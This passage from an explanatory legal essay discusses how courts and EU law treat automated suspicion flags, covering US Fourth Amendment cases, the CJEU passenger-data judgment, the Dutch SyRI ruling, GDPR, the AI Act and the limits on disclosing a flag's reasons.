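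Selbst also doubts that a story contributes anything except more facts. Both scholars discuss Andrew Sokolow, an air passenger who paid $2,100 in $20 bills for tickets and flew about 20 hours round trip to spend 48 hours in Miami. The Supreme Court found these and a few other facts suspicious in combination, though each was innocent by itself. The trip would have looked ordinary if it had been the weekend of the Super Bowl. Brennan-Marquez thinks this shows the need for a narrative, but Selbst sees the Super Bowl as one more fact that a model could include.

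Selbst seems right that testing can answer many of a judge's questions, which weakens the fifth premise. But he also wants judges to supply facts that the model missed, and they can do that only if they know which facts it used. If the model already accounted for the Super Bowl, a judge who lowered the suspicion because of the game would count it twice. So even on his view, a flag needs to come with a list of the facts the model used.

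The acceptable error rate depends on what action follows the flag. A flag with 29% precision can justify a bank's reading its own records about a customer, but it would be a poor reason to search her home.

### What American courts ask

According to *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (Berman, 2020), US courts have consistently found that statistical likelihoods put forward by people are not individualised enough to meet even the most permissive legal standards. Berman argues that more accurate predictions from AI will force courts to reconsider the question.

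In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant for a tavern searched its customers and found heroin on one of them. The Supreme Court held that being in the tavern did not give the police probable cause to search him. Brennan-Marquez thinks the Court would have ruled the same way even if a study had shown that 51% of afternoon customers had links to drugs. That is plausible, but it is a guess about a hypothetical case.

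Sniffer dogs are a closer parallel to detectors, because a dog can't give reasons either. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court refused to impose a fixed checklist for proving that a dog was reliable, and told judges to consider all the circumstances. Brennan-Marquez writes that lower courts now usually look at the dog's performance in controlled tests and then at the particular alert. One court rejected an alert by a well-trained dog mainly because of the sweltering heat and the unfamiliar situation. Investigators could treat a detector the same way, by first checking its error rate and then asking whether this case resembles the cases used to measure that rate.

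The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it generally doesn't cover a bank or an online platform that reviews its own records on its own initiative.

### The passenger-data judgment

European judges have dealt with flags more directly. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send passengers' booking data (passenger name records, or PNR) to a unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria" meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A Belgian human-rights group, the Ligue des droits humains, challenged the Belgian law based on the directive.

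The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022) upheld the directive but read it narrowly. Paragraph 194 bars self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention or review. The Court based this prohibition on the word "pre-determined".

Paragraph 195 adds two practical reasons. Such technology could make the required human review pointless, and because it is opaque, "it might be impossible to understand the reason" for a match. A traveller might then be unable to challenge the match in court, especially by arguing that it was discriminatory.

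The Court also held, in paragraph 200, that the criteria must take account of exonerating circumstances as well as incriminating ones. Many of the detectors described earlier would need new inputs to meet that standard. Paragraphs 202 to 213 set out the safeguards.

| Paragraph | What the Court held |
|---|---|
| 202 | The limits on automated assessment apply throughout the processing, as well as when the unit sets its criteria |
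| 203 | A person must review every match, to catch false positives and discriminatory results |
| 204 | The unit must not pass a match on without reasonable suspicion, or if it has reason to believe the processing discriminates |
| 205–206 | Member states must set clear and precise rules, and the unit must have objective criteria for the review |
| 207 | The unit must document the processing, including the human review |
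| 208–209 | Authorities must not take a harmful decision on the automated result alone; where applicable, the human review prevails; they must check that both were lawful |
| 210 | The person must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, in order to decide whether to go to court, but need not learn the criteria at this stage |
| 211 | The court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria; so must the person, except where state security is at risk |
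| 212 | The unit's data protection officer must have access to the criteria and databases, and the national supervisory authority may investigate them |
| 213 | Read this way, the directive's rules on automated assessment are compatible with fundamental rights |

Most of these duties begin with the match, before anyone has made a decision about the traveller. Under paragraph 208, the authorities may also have to prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's. This gives the reviewer more authority than the call screeners in Allegheny County, who needed a supervisor's approval to depart from a mandatory label.

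### What critics found missing

The ban in paragraph 194 may not cover a classifier that engineers train once, freeze and approve, because such a classifier doesn't change its own criteria. It could still be too opaque to satisfy paragraph 195. In *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, Thönnes (2022) accepts that the two paragraphs may cover most of the AI software then available. But security agencies could get around them by using systems that people help train or software that gives satisfactory reasons.

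Software that gives true reasons would address the Court's concern. But a false reason can also seem satisfactory, so a court should ask for the results of faithfulness tests along with the explanation.

Thönnes also looked in the judgment for the "objective review criteria" that member states must establish and found none. Thönnes does not believe that any criteria would let reviewers cope with the number of false positives. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten in a million passengers are real targets, and that the software flags eight of them along with 0.1% of everybody else. The reviewers receive about 1,008 matches, of which 1,000 are false. If they recognise 90% of the real targets, they must also clear more than 99% of the flagged innocent travellers for most of the people they pass on to be real targets. The experienced security analysts mentioned in the first section correctly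 rejected 70–80% of false alerts.

Thönnes would have preferred the Court to strike down the directive, and discloses having worked for an organisation that brought a similar case. But the objection about false positives follows from the base rate, so it doesn't depend on that preference.

Paragraph 210 has a different weakness. In Verfassungsblog's *Challenging Bias and Discrimination in Automated Border Decisions* (2023), Evelien Brouwer asks how travellers can estimate their chances in court without knowing the criteria. The Court relied on an earlier case about people refused visas because an unnamed country had objected. In that case, it ruled that applicants must be able to find out the reasons and that a judge can order the authority to supply them. This helps, but travellers may have to sue before they can find out whether they have a good case.

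Someone who never hears about the match can't even do that. Thönnes reads paragraph 210 as apparently creating a duty to notify people, but notes that the directive's text contains no such duty.

### The Dutch welfare system

A Dutch court had already ruled on a system that kept both the criteria and the flags secret. Authorities used SyRI (System Risk Indication) in selected neighbourhoods to find possible benefit and tax fraud by combining records from several government bodies. An inspectorate analysed the software's hits and could then issue a "risk report" marking a person as worth investigating.

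On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had not published the risk model or its indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour to them. It also hadn't given the court enough verifiable information to test its account of how SyRI worked. The law did not require anyone to tell people individually that they were the subject of a risk report.

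The court found that SyRI's safeguards were too weak for anyone to check whether the system discriminated, though it did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone. Discrimination was a real risk in the Netherlands. In the separate child-benefits scandal, as Brouwer recounts, the tax authorities' automated risk assessment used criteria such as dual nationality.

The court held that the risk report significantly affected a person's private life even though it had no direct legal consequence. This is the most useful part of the ruling for flags in general, because it means an agency can't escape scrutiny merely by calling its output a reason to investigate.

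### When a flag becomes a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. These rules normally don't cover a flag if an investigator makes a real judgment about it, though people can still ask for a copy of their data, subject to exceptions.

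Whether a flag counts as an automated decision depends on what the investigator does with it. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a flag that investigators approve without reading might be one too.

In case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit too poor. The Court held that the agency must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. Telling the customer how far different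 personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

That last suggestion describes a counterfactual, like the statement that the student's account would not have been flagged without the $8,600 payment. The word "actually" rules out a plausible explanation that misdescribes the detector.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the maker to supply instructions that help users interpret the output and that state the system's accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand those limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Article 86 gives an affected person the right to a clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

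| Provision | Who benefits | Does it cover a flag? | Date of application, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14 | The people overseeing it | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86 | The person affected | Only if it leads to a decision with legal or similarly significant effects | 2 August 2026, but open to dispute |

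An amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, as National Law Review reports, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 13 and 14.

Article 86 is in a later chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* reports that the general date of 2 August 2026 hasn't moved, so it seems to apply already. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in the delayed part. A company could therefore argue that nobody can use the right in Article 86 until December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

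Many flagging systems will fall outside all three articles. The list of high-risk uses includes deciding on public benefits, monitoring workers and profiling people in criminal investigations, so a welfare agency's fraud detector probably qualifies. The entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and a bank's mule detector probably isn't high-risk either.

The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human assessment, but the exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, as most detectors of suspicious customers or claimants do.

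Where the Act applies, investigators will have a claim to information as soon as the flag arrives. The person flagged has no such claim until there is a decision, and may never learn of the flag if the case closes without one.

### What disclosure can give away

Secrecy keeps criminals from learning to stay below a threshold, such as the bank's limit of eight new payers, but some triggers are hard to avoid even when everyone knows them. In Brennan-Marquez's electricity example, drug manufacturers can't do without the power, so knowing the trigger would help them little. Before withholding a reason, an organisation should ask how hard it would be for a guilty person to avoid the trigger once they knew it. Publishing an error rate reveals almost nothing about how to avoid being flagged, and the same is often true of a rule no longer in use.

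Selbst raises the less familiar objection that honest people might avoid lawful acts if the public knew which ones look criminal. The student, for example, might refuse to collect money for the next trip. Selbst suggests reducing false positives and, in the meantime, staying publicly vague about what triggers them. Vagueness protects people who have never been flagged, but it does little for the student, who needs to know what to explain.

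Money-laundering law restricts disclosure more strictly. American law prohibits revealing a suspicious activity report or any information that would show one exists, and EU law has a similar ban. The American ban doesn't cover the underlying transactions, so the bank can ask the student about her twelve payments. If the bank reports her by mistake, she will probably never get to correct the report, which makes independent checks of a sample of reports more important.

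Trade secrets are a weaker ground for refusal, at least in Europe. In C-203/22 the Court held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. National law can't exclude access as a general rule.

American courts have been more accommodating. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consider a commercial risk score at sentencing even though its maker kept the method secret, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. A public agency can avoid much of this conflict by demanding access for auditors and courts before it buys a detector.

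### Different reasons for different readers

These limits all allow an organisation to disclose some information to some people. The passenger-data judgment already distinguishes between what a traveller learns at first and what a judge can see, and a bank or agency could extend that distinction.

| Reader | What to disclose | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The purpose of the system, the kinds of data it uses, its error rates | Current thresholds |
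| The person flagged | The records in question and what would clear them up | Current thresholds, and anything the law forbids revealing |
| The investigator | The full flag, in stages where an early look could bias the reading | Irrelevant personal details |
| The regulator or court | Everything, including the criteria, test results and the investigator's notes | Nothing, though some of it may need a closed hearing |

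A serious weakness of closed hearings is that the person flagged isn't there to tell the judge about facts the criteria don't show, such as a holiday. In the 2013 *ZZ* case, about a man refused entry to the United Kingdom on security grounds, the Court of Justice held that the person must learn at least the essence of the grounds.

It is usually safer to disclose the facts behind a flag than the test that raised it. The bank could write to the student: "Please tell us the purpose of the twelve payments on your account between 4 and 8 May." She could answer with the travel booking, and the letter wouldn't reveal the limit of eight payers or which detector had fired.

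The judge in the New York case objected to "furtive movements", a standard reason on the police's forms, as vague and subjective. One officer testified that the term could include changing direction or getting a little nervous. In 36% of the forms, the officer had not identified a suspected crime. "Unusual account activity" has both faults, since it fits thousands of customers and doesn't specify a suspected offence.

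Counterfactuals worked poorly for another reason. Yacoby and colleagues (2022), in *If It Didn't Happen, Why Would I Change My Decision?*, showed eight sitting US state judges pretrial risk assessments of defendants, with statements of how the results would change if some facts were different. At first the judges mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. Once they understood, they ignored the counterfactuals because their job was to decide about the actual defendant.

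The judges' objection makes sense, although eight judges are a small sample and bail decisions are not reviews of flags. It suggests using the same counterfactual differently for each reader. The counterfactual can show the student which payment to explain. For a judge, it would be better to start with the payment itself, what the bank knew about the recipient, and why the investigator thought a crime was more likely than a group holiday.
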